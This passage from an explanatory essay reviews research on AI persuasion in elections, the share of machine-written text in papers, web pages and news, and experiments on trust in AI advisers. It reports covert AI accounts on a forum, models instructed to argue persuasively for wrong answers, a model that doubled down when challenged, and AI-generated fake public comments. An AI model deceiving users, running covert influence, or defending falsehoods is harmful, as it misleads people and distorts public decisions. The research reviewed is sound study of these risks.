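Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion, arguing that if AI persuasion worked, the midterms should have shown it. By his figures, Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-made advertisements, so a late swing produced by those advertisements should have given them better results than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did better than predicted, by roughly four points in the races that mattered most, and Republicans lost badly.

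That is weak evidence about one tool. Polls can easily miss by four points for many reasons, such as who answers them and who turns out. The texting example suggests that a chatbot campaign would change the result by a few hundredths of a point, which nobody could detect behind an error a hundred times as large. Advertisements that ran in September would also have affected the October polls, so they would not have caused a surprise on election day. And a campaign that uses AI to make an advertisement would probably have run an ordinary one otherwise, and the national result doesn't show how much better or worse the AI version did. The midterms do rule out a very large effect, in which a party could gain several points with AI-made advertisements, but they don't rule out anything smaller.

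The failures of known influence operations have a similar weakness as evidence. Investigators can only assess the operations they find, and clumsy ones that reply to their own posts are easier to find than good ones. The Zurich test shows that a good operation could go undetected. Its accounts argued with people on a busy forum for months, and the moderators found out because the researchers told them. But an operation that influenced much of the public would have to reach that many people, and material that spreads so widely attracts journalists and investigators. Undetected successes are therefore more likely to be small or local. An operation could also seek influence without a mass audience by writing to people whose job is to read their mail, such as legislators.

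A better reason to doubt the sceptics is that many people now choose to consult chatbots, whereas the sceptics' argument assumes that AI has to reach people who haven't asked for it. In a September 2026 survey cited in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), 11% of registered voters said they had used AI chatbots for election information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how best to stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude linked to voter guides and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council.

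In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 American adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help decide whom to vote for. But 11% of voters is more than 30 times the share who stayed to talk in the texting example.

The eight-week trial gives a rough idea of what this reach could mean. If every chatbot those voters used quietly leaned towards the same side and moved them by 0.85 points (equivalent to 0.034 standard deviations), the average shift among all registered voters would be about 0.09 points, nearly three times the average in the texting example. If the chatbots had the 9-point effect of an open conversation, the average shift would be about 1 point, enough to decide a close national election. Both figures are upper limits in one respect, since they require rival companies to lean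 the same way. A company that openly argued for one party would also soon lose users from the other.

An outsider might also try to bias the answers. Chen and colleagues warn that people who gained control of widely used AI systems could exploit the public's reliance on them for political advice. Bias could also arise without anyone intending it. Many chatbots now remember things about their users, and *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* sets out an experiment to test whether this changes the sources they cite. The experiment holds the question and the available search results constant and varies only what the system remembers about the user. If two voters ask the same question about a candidate and get different sources, neither will see what the other was shown.

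## Measurements of machine-written text and its effect on institutions

Floridi and Chiriatti's most confident prediction was that the amount of text would soar once writing cost almost nothing, and that much of it would be "semantic garbage". To test this, researchers first need to know how much text is now machine-written, which is hard to find out because people rarely say when they have used a language model.

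### Counting words

Language models overuse certain words, which can reveal a model's influence on a large body of text even when no single document proves it. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) listed 379 such words, including "delves", "potential" and "these". In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) then searched for them in 1.2 million biomedical papers.

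For each word, they fitted a straight line to its use from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to estimate how many papers would contain it if nobody had used a language model. For December 2025, the line put "these" in 33% of abstracts, but 50% contained it. The share of abstracts written with AI must be larger than this gap of 17 percentage points, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. If *q* is the observed frequency, *h* the frequency in purely human text, *m* the frequency in AI-assisted text and *β* the AI-assisted share, then:

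*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βm*, so *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

Nobody can observe *m*, but it cannot exceed 1. So *β* must be at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%.

One word gives a weak estimate because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a large set. If 60% of purely human papers would contain a word from the set and 95% of actual papers do (invented figures), the AI-assisted share is at least 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5%. This minimum is close to the true share because nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one of so many words.

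By this method, 89% of the papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Earlier studies put the share for 2024 at 12% to 16% because they used the simple gap, while the new method gives 52%. The higher figures also fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing.

The 89% includes papers whose authors used a model for a single paragraph, and the method cannot show whether the model wrote that paragraph or only corrected its grammar. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

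The result also depends on scientists' own word use following the straight line. If they pick up words that models overuse by reading them, the estimate is too high, and if they learn to avoid those words, it is too low. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, after it had become notorious as a sign of AI. Relying on a single marker is even riskier. Czuma (2026), in *The em—dash em—beds in Congress*, found that dashes had become more common in press releases from members of the US Congress, but acknowledged that new staff after the 2024 election could explain part of the rise.

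Another method compares a body of text with samples that a model wrote on request, and estimates the mixture of human and machine text that would produce the observed word frequencies. The estimate depends on the model and the request. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that used this method on the same data and got 35% and 18%.

### Correcting a detector's mistakes

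Detection software judges one text at a time. Its mistakes matter less for an overall estimate, provided that researchers know how often it makes them:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of machine text caught − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 25% of a set of web pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones. If it catches 72% of the machine-written pages, about 30% of the set is machine-written. If it catches 90%, the share is about 24%.

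In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They measured false positives on pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published machine-written text. Their main detector had wrongly flagged 1% of human texts in earlier tests, but it flagged 4.5% of these old pages in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The detector seems to have reacted to website templates as well as prose.

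Measuring how much machine text a detector misses is harder, because researchers need texts known to be machine-written, and much of the available test material comes from 2023 models. In 2025, the open-source detector Binoculars helped He and Govindan (2026, *DeGenTWeb*) identify almost all the websites they had made with a commercial AI site builder. After the company overhauled its builder in September 2026, the same procedure missed all 67 of their new sites. A commercial detector identified all 67, but using it on the whole web would have cost over 300 times as much. Estimates that rely on open-source detectors are therefore probably too low for the newest text.

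### How much of the web

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages in other languages, though the second figure is rough because the detector caught little more than a third of non-English machine text in tests.

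Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same open detector but gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which made up about 42% of the archive, while Pew reports no minimum length. If those short pages contained no machine text, including them would reduce their 33% to about 19%. Pew also didn't adjust for machine text that the detector missed. A detector that catches 72% of machine text would then flag about 14% of pages, and Pew's stricter threshold may account for the remaining difference.

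Both figures include pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT, so the share among new pages is higher. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated that 35% of websites published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these may not be typical.

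A growing share of machine-written text doesn't prove that there is more text overall, because machines could be writing what people used to write. Sites that switched to machine-written text provide better evidence. Among sites in Bing's search results that existed before ChatGPT, the typical site that became mostly machine-written had 2.3 times as many new pages archived after ChatGPT's release as before it. For other sites, the figure was 0.7. Archived pages are only a rough guide to how much a site published.

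### News, press releases and forums

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial AI-text detector on 186,000 articles from 1,528 newspapers. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used word frequencies to estimate how much of several kinds of official and business text was machine-written. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 9 million long comments from 51 Reddit communities for machine-written text.

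| Kind of text | Date | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% of articles, wholly or partly | Russell and colleagues |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 24% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 18% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | July to September 2024 | 14% of text | Liang and colleagues |
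| Long Reddit comments, highest month in any community | February 2023 | 8% of comments | La Cava and colleagues |

The detector flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger papers. Weather reports, which newspapers automated before language models existed, had the highest rate of any subject. Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* were flagged at more than six times the rate of news articles in the same papers. Some of the flagged opinion pieces carried the names of senators and Nobel laureates.

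The figures for press releases and complaints are about two years old. They rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether everyone who wanted to use a model was already doing so or whether text from newer models had become harder to detect. Machine-written text on the web has grown at an accelerating rate since 2025, so it is doubtful that the use of models in writing generally had reached a limit.

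Reddit had less machine text than the other platforms. La Cava and colleagues' estimate is deliberately low because they counted only comments that their detector classified as machine-written with at least 99% confidence. But *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) also found a smaller increase on Reddit than on the publishing site Medium or the question-and-answer site Quora. In La Cava and colleagues' data, discussion communities had the lowest rates, perhaps because people go there to express their own opinions.

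### Is it garbage?

Some of this text fits Floridi and Chiriatti's description. The researchers He and Govindan found 18 websites whose advertising income all went to one account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites had published more than 290,000 posts. Another 32 sites carried no advertisements and existed to link to other sites, whose owners paid for the links to rank higher in search results. The text on these sites could serve that purpose even if nobody read it.

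Almost 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in the Common Crawl sample were clearly run to make money, compared with 60% of other sites. They were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that their owners earn money from people who visit once. But many belonged to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that needed a description of their services. Such descriptions may be dull, but they can still be useful to customers.

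Dolezal and colleagues tried to measure worthlessness more systematically. They took monthly samples of new websites from 2022 to 2025 and checked whether certain faults became more common as machine text did. Two of the faults, similarity in meaning and excessive positivity, became more common. Machine-written sites had an average similarity score of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites, and a positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34. The researchers found no significant association between machine text and factual errors, missing links to sources, padding or uniform style. Most of the Americans they surveyed believed that all of these faults were increasing.

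That is weak reassurance. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. The correlation for uniform style was 0.24, below that threshold but in the direction people feared. The test for padding measured how much the text could be compressed, which detects repeated wording but not wordiness without repetition.

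Accuracy did suffer in newspapers. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles that the detector labelled as AI-generated, and such claims were 8.2 times as likely there as in articles it labelled as human-written. Only seven of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI. Errors in a local paper also matter more than errors on a niche website, because residents may have no other source of local news.

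Scientific papers have changed less than the 89% figure might suggest. Bekkerman and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in structure, vocabulary and range of topics continued as before. The density of scientific terms kept rising. An apparent increase in similarity among biomedical papers largely disappeared once the researchers removed standard passages about licences and authors' roles.

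Bekkerman and colleagues call the change in vocabulary negligible because it affected about a thousand words out of tens of millions. That comparison understates the change, since most of those millions are rare terms. Of the 14,484 common words they tested, about 7% had clearly shifted. Still, their findings are compatible with the 89% figure. If scientists mostly use models to polish papers they would have written anyway, nearly every paper will contain traces of AI while the science stays much the same. These measures also cannot show whether a paper's results are true or worth publishing.

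### How much of it people find

Machine text does little harm on a page that nobody visits, so where it appears matters more than how much of it there is. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contained machine text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union. The most connected group has only about 900 sites, but someone clicking links at random would spend roughly 30% of their time there. Sites in the two least connected groups accounted for 79% of the growth in machine text since 2021.

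Most people find pages through a search engine, though, not by clicking links at random. In 2025, the researchers He and Govindan gave Bing 10,000 how-to questions. For 44% of them, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked machine-written sites only slightly lower than the others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

Chatbots also cite such pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the sources cited were AI-generated. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may therefore read its summary of an AI-generated article without seeing the invented author and the advertisements that might have made them suspicious.

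None of these studies counted readers, but they show that machine text appears where people are likely to find it. On Reddit, where votes roughly indicate attention, machine-written comments scored about as well as human ones. Machine text has spread fastest on the web's periphery, but search engines and chatbots show some of it to people who would never have visited those sites.

### When a letter stops meaning anything

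Text that takes little effort to produce can also do damage when nobody believes it, because many institutions use writing to find out who is serious. A carefully written job application tells an employer something about the applicant, partly because it took effort. The economist Michael Spence set out the general idea in 1973: an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have that quality.

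Suppose 100 people want an interview that each of them values at 20. Twenty are serious applicants who know the field, and writing a good letter would take them time and effort they value at 10. The other 80 would need time and effort they value at 30 to write an equally good letter. The employer interviews everyone who sends a good letter.

| | Serious applicants (20) | Others (80) |
|---|---|---|
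| Gain from writing when letters are costly | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| Do they write? | Yes | No |
| Gain from writing when letters cost almost nothing | About 20 | About 20 |
| Do they write? | Yes | Yes |

At first the employer receives 20 letters, all from serious applicants. Once a language model makes letters almost effortless to write, 100 arrive, and the employer can't tell from them who is serious. If the employer still has time for only 20 interviews and picks people at random, about four will go to serious applicants. Each serious applicant now has a one-in-five chance of an interview worth 20, so their expected gain falls from 10 to 4, even though their letters take almost no effort. The employer is also worse off, because most of the people interviewed are unsuitable.

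This can happen even if letters still cost something to write. A letter separates serious applicants from the others only while an interview is worth more than the letter costs a serious applicant and less than it costs the others. Once the others can write a letter for 19, they will apply too. No one has to lie or persuade for this to happen. Every letter could be truthful, and the employer could know that a model wrote them all.

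### Cover letters and scientific papers

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this problem on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small coding jobs and send a short written proposal. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

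After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to how well a proposal was tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort to write.

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before AI and removed the written signal from it. Workers in the top fifth for ability were then hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Unlike the employer in the example above, employers as a whole gained by less than 1%, because the lower wages made up for the weaker workers they hired. The able workers bore most of the loss. These figures come from a simulation in which proposals carry no information, so they do not measure what has happened on the site.

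Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference by mid-2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who once used complex prose as a quick sign of careful work would now be misled by it.

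Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may turn to other shortcuts, such as the fame of an author's university. That would hurt capable newcomers, much as the loss of tailored proposals hurts capable freelancers.

### Legislators, public comments and bug reports

A letter to a politician is also a signal that a constituent cares enough about an issue to write. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 U.S. state legislators. People wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the rest. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds about equally often. On the other three, the response rate for GPT-3's emails was only about two percentage points lower.

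A reply does not mean that the legislator changed their mind, and many replies are routine. But the experiment shows that even a 2020 model could take up legislators' time and give them a false picture of what voters wanted. If legislators respond by ignoring letters, constituents who write their own will not be heard.

Public consultations have the same weakness. In 2025 opponents of proposed limits on gas appliances in Southern California used an AI-powered campaign platform to send the regional air-quality agency more than 20,000 comments. When staff contacted a few of the people named as authors, some said they had not written to the agency. Such campaigns are possible without AI, as New York's attorney general showed in finding that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a federal agency received in 2017 about internet regulation were fake. But many of those comments repeated the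 same sentences, and a language model can easily word every comment differently.

Other institutions have stopped accepting or rewarding some kinds of submissions. In October 2025 arXiv, the largest preprint site for computer science, stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers in that field unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because it was receiving too many and authors could produce them quickly with AI. At the end of January 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because people hoping for a reward had sent them many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. An expert may need hours to disprove a report that takes seconds to generate.

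Suspicion of AI use can also harm writers who did not use it. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote. If the denial is true, the author has unfairly lost much of the benefit of winning.

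### Who gains from cheaper writing

The old signals were sometimes unfair. Suppose one of the serious applicants in the example knows the work well but writes English as a second language, so a good letter takes them 25 units of effort instead of 10. They would not apply, and the employer would never learn what they could do. If a language model makes the letter easier to write, they can compete.

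Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of AI assistance in 2025, compared with 37% from countries where most people are. By country, the estimates ranged from 28% for Britain to 85% for South Korea. Before 2023, the two groups of papers differed clearly in how often they used the marker words, many of which are fairly advanced English. By 2025 the difference had almost vanished.

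Scientists whose first language is not English also seem to gain the most. After their first AI-assisted paper, scientists posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar scientists who had not used AI, depending on the site. Kusumegi and colleagues put the increase at 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and at 24% to 46% for researchers with European names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language. AI also probably did not cause all of the increase, because scientists may have started using a model when they already had several papers to write.

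Some of the extra papers are probably good work that language barriers had held back, and others are weak papers that were once too much trouble to write. Researchers who used AI also cited newer and less famous work, which suggests that they read more widely, or at least that a model found more for them to cite.

People also benefit from AI writing help outside science, for example when they complain about banks and lenders. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted text in complaints from areas where fewer people have degrees, 19.9% compared with 17.4% elsewhere. A regulator reading these complaints wants to know what the bank did, and an overcharged customer has the same case whether or not they can write a formal letter.

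## Surveys and experiments on trust

Readers who know that machine text is common, and that they probably can't recognise it, might believe machines too readily or start doubting everyone, including honest people. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that such readers would have good reason to doubt even arguments that people wrote.

The article assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful. People usually treat being convinced by an argument as some evidence for its conclusion, because it is easier to argue well for something true. If a machine can argue equally well for anything, being convinced is no longer evidence. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Suppose a thermometer shows 30 °C and its owner then learns that many thermometers of that make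 show random numbers. The owner loses the reason for thinking it is 30 °C without gaining any evidence that it is cooler.

If true and false conclusions are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(true | convinced) = P(convinced | true) / [P(convinced | true) + P(convinced | false)]

Suppose half of all conclusions are true, and human arguments convince a reader 60% of the time when the conclusion is true and 30% when it is false (all these figures are invented). A conclusion that convinces the reader then has a 67% chance of being true. If machine arguments convince the reader 90% of the time either way, that chance is 50%, so the reader has learned nothing. If half of all arguments come from machines and the reader can't tell which, the chance is 56%. Human arguments then lose most of their value as evidence, even though they are as good as before.

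This applies only when someone concludes that a claim is probably true because the text convinced them. Someone who checks the accident figures cited in a letter about a bus lane has evidence that does not depend on how well the letter is argued. The article also warns of more motivated reasoning, since people could always get a good argument for what they want to believe.

The calculation works without the premise about superhuman persuasion, which is a forecast. It requires only that machines argue almost as convincingly for falsehoods as for truths. Costello and colleagues found roughly this when models could lie about conspiracy theories.

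### Advice that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when an adviser is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, including whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

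In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5 and the participants were psychology students. Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation:

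| Last question | Participants learned the correct answers as they went | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants relied less on the unhelpful adviser only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Otherwise, being wrong four times in a row cost the adviser nothing. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.)

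The result in the last row is more worrying than the 61% in the first. Participants in the first row had been close to guessing, and about 40% would have switched by chance. Those in the last row had the correct answer and were 95% confident on average, yet almost half gave it up, even though the adviser had already argued for four wrong answers.

In the study by Jones and colleagues, reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser. In ordinary life such evidence often comes late or never, since people tend to ask about things they don't know. Questioning the assistant may not help either. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees in which a model defended its original answer more strongly the more they challenged it.

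The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other paid participants. People ended up with the model's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human adviser's in 65%. Past accuracy also made more difference for the model. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the model's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

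Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in the model, but people may simply have found its explanations better. The human advisers often had to defend an answer they had not chosen, and the model's messages were about four times as long. Recognising the model as AI did not protect people from its influence, since 94% of those who talked to it realised what it was.

This experiment also provides measured figures for the calculation above, because the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong in the last conversation. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, so an answer that convinced someone had a 66% chance of being correct. The model persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which lowers that chance to 55%. The difference between the human advisers and the model could be due to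 chance, and the researchers had told the model to defend wrong answers. An ordinary assistant that usually tries to give the right answer is a much better guide, but a user who doesn't know an assistant's instructions can't learn much from how convincing it is.

Floridi and Chiriatti predicted that gullible people would accept a text generator's answer as final. These results suggest that the problem extends well beyond gullible people. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted better, but scoring one standard deviation higher on that trait reduced the adviser's success by only about 4 percentage points. In the third experiment, showing people the correct answers reduced the unhelpful adviser's success from 48% to 21%.

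It's also hard to say who is gullible. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that the people whose opinions changed most were more agreeable and extraverted, and had more trust in language models. They also scored higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking, even though that trait protected people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Perhaps enjoying effortful thinking helps people find the error in a physics puzzle but makes them more open to arguments on social questions that have no agreed answer.

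### Arguing less with a machine

People may also give in to a machine because they see no point in arguing with it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

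In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino thinks people therefore have one less reason to object to an AI, because they usually defend their views partly to change the other person's mind. Objecting less would then make them more open to the other side.

Floridi and Chiriatti worried about people who treat a text generator as an oracle, but people who consider it no more intelligent than an old typewriter may also leave its claims unchallenged.

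Other evidence suggests the opposite. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of its arguments. In the moral choices experiment described earlier, people agreed less with a justification if they thought a machine had written it.

The setting may explain the difference. People have more reason to look for weaknesses in a debate than in a chat about exercise, and someone reading a written justification has nobody to argue with. Suspicion can also result from weak arguments rather than cause criticism. Tomaino's experiments avoid that problem because the researchers controlled what each participant believed about their partner. But people may argue much harder with a chatbot about abortion or their own medical treatment than about when to go running.

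### Labels and admissions

When people judge a text rather than talk with its author, learning that AI was involved usually lowers their trust. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw a version written by ChatGPT. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they were to share them.

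Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling it as false lowered them by 9.33, so participants did not treat the two labels as equivalent. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether ChatGPT or a person had written it. The writing itself did not cause the drop, since participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals when there were no labels.

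The second experiment tested what people thought the label meant. Some participants read that AI had only improved the style, some that it had written a first draft, and some that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings only when participants read the last explanation or no explanation. Without an explanation, readers apparently assume that no person was involved, which is often wrong, since many articles and scientific papers mix human and machine writing.

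People who admit to using AI face similar distrust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this for work including written communication, data analysis and art, and for people including supervisors, subordinates and professors. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Making disclosure compulsory did not remove it either.

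Disclosing the use of AI lowers trust, but being exposed by someone else lowers it more. Whether disclosure is the better choice therefore depends on the risk of getting caught. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in a consultant by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25 (invented figures). If the chance of exposure is *p*, keeping quiet lowers trust by 25*p* points on average, which is less than 10 whenever *p* is below 40%. Since most readers can't recognise machine text, many users will reasonably expect to go undetected.

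This can lead readers to misjudge whom to trust. They trust people less for being open about using AI, while those who hide it keep their reputation unless someone finds out. The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, but the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports that the researchers don't know whether it will.

### Doubt about true reports

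*Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults on the effects of short videos about how people can make political disinformation or art with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The videos made participants more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

Signal detection analysis separates these two effects. Its usual measure of how well someone can tell true from false is:

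*d*′ = *z*(share of true items believed) − *z*(share of false items believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 69% becomes about 0.5. Suppose a reader believes 69% of true reports and 31% of false ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1. After a warning, the reader believes 50% of true reports and 16% of false ones. *d*′ is still 1 because the reader has become more skeptical of all reports but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

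This extra suspicion does the most harm to people who mostly read reliable news. If one report in ten is false, a general warning lowers the share of reports that readers judge correctly from 69% to about 53%. If half the reports are false, the share falls only from 69% to 67%.

Politicians can take advantage of such doubt by dismissing true reports as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". For example, the American mayor Jim Fouts was recorded insulting women and Black people. He called the recordings "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

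In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic of dismissing real scandals as fake in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians from text or, in two of the experiments, from video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

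Both versions raised support for the politician among supporters of different parties when the scandal was reported in text, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They mostly failed against video. People probably find it easier to imagine that a journalist invented a quotation than that someone fabricated a recording of it.

That difference may not last. Schiff and colleagues submitted their article in April 2022, before people could make a convincing fake video by typing a description. As people learn how easy such fakes are to make, politicians may find it easier to dismiss real recordings too.

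The experiments don't show that fear of AI caused the liar's dividend. Calling a report fake worked at least as well as a plain denial, but not clearly better, and politicians were denying scandals long before AI. It also didn't consistently reduce people's belief in the scandal, so some participants may have welcomed an excuse to keep supporting someone they liked. The false claims generally left trust in the media unchanged. A single lie of this kind can therefore help a politician without making the public distrust everything, though the experiments could not test the effect of years of such lies.

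### What people say and what they do

Most surveys measure how much people trust AI or the news in general. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI. Yet the American participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations. Both can be true because people answering a survey are considering AI as a whole, including its effects on jobs and the companies behind it, whereas a person with a physics question is reading a particular explanation.

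Cross-country surveys on news have a similar limitation, because people can only report the AI use they notice. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* gives figures from a 2025 survey of about 12,000 people in six countries by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Although 77% followed the news daily, only 6% used generative AI to get news each week. Only 19% said they saw AI labels on news every day, and another 28% said they saw them every week. Few newspapers disclose their use of AI, so people who say they avoid AI news may be reading it without knowing.

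People's ratings of a particular adviser are more informative, but still don't predict whether they will take its advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who saw the correct answers rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just taken its advice. They could see that it was often wrong but not why, and they thought honest error was about as likely as deliberate deception.

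*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, found that trust and use can move in opposite directions. The experiment randomly assigned readers to one of two picture quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated images from real photographs, and the other asked in which countries photographs had been taken. The first was meant to show readers how hard fakes are to spot, and they got 28% of its questions right, compared with 88% in the other quiz.

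More than 17,000 people took part in February and March 2025, about 94% of them subscribers. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. But compared with the control group, readers who had taken the quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later.

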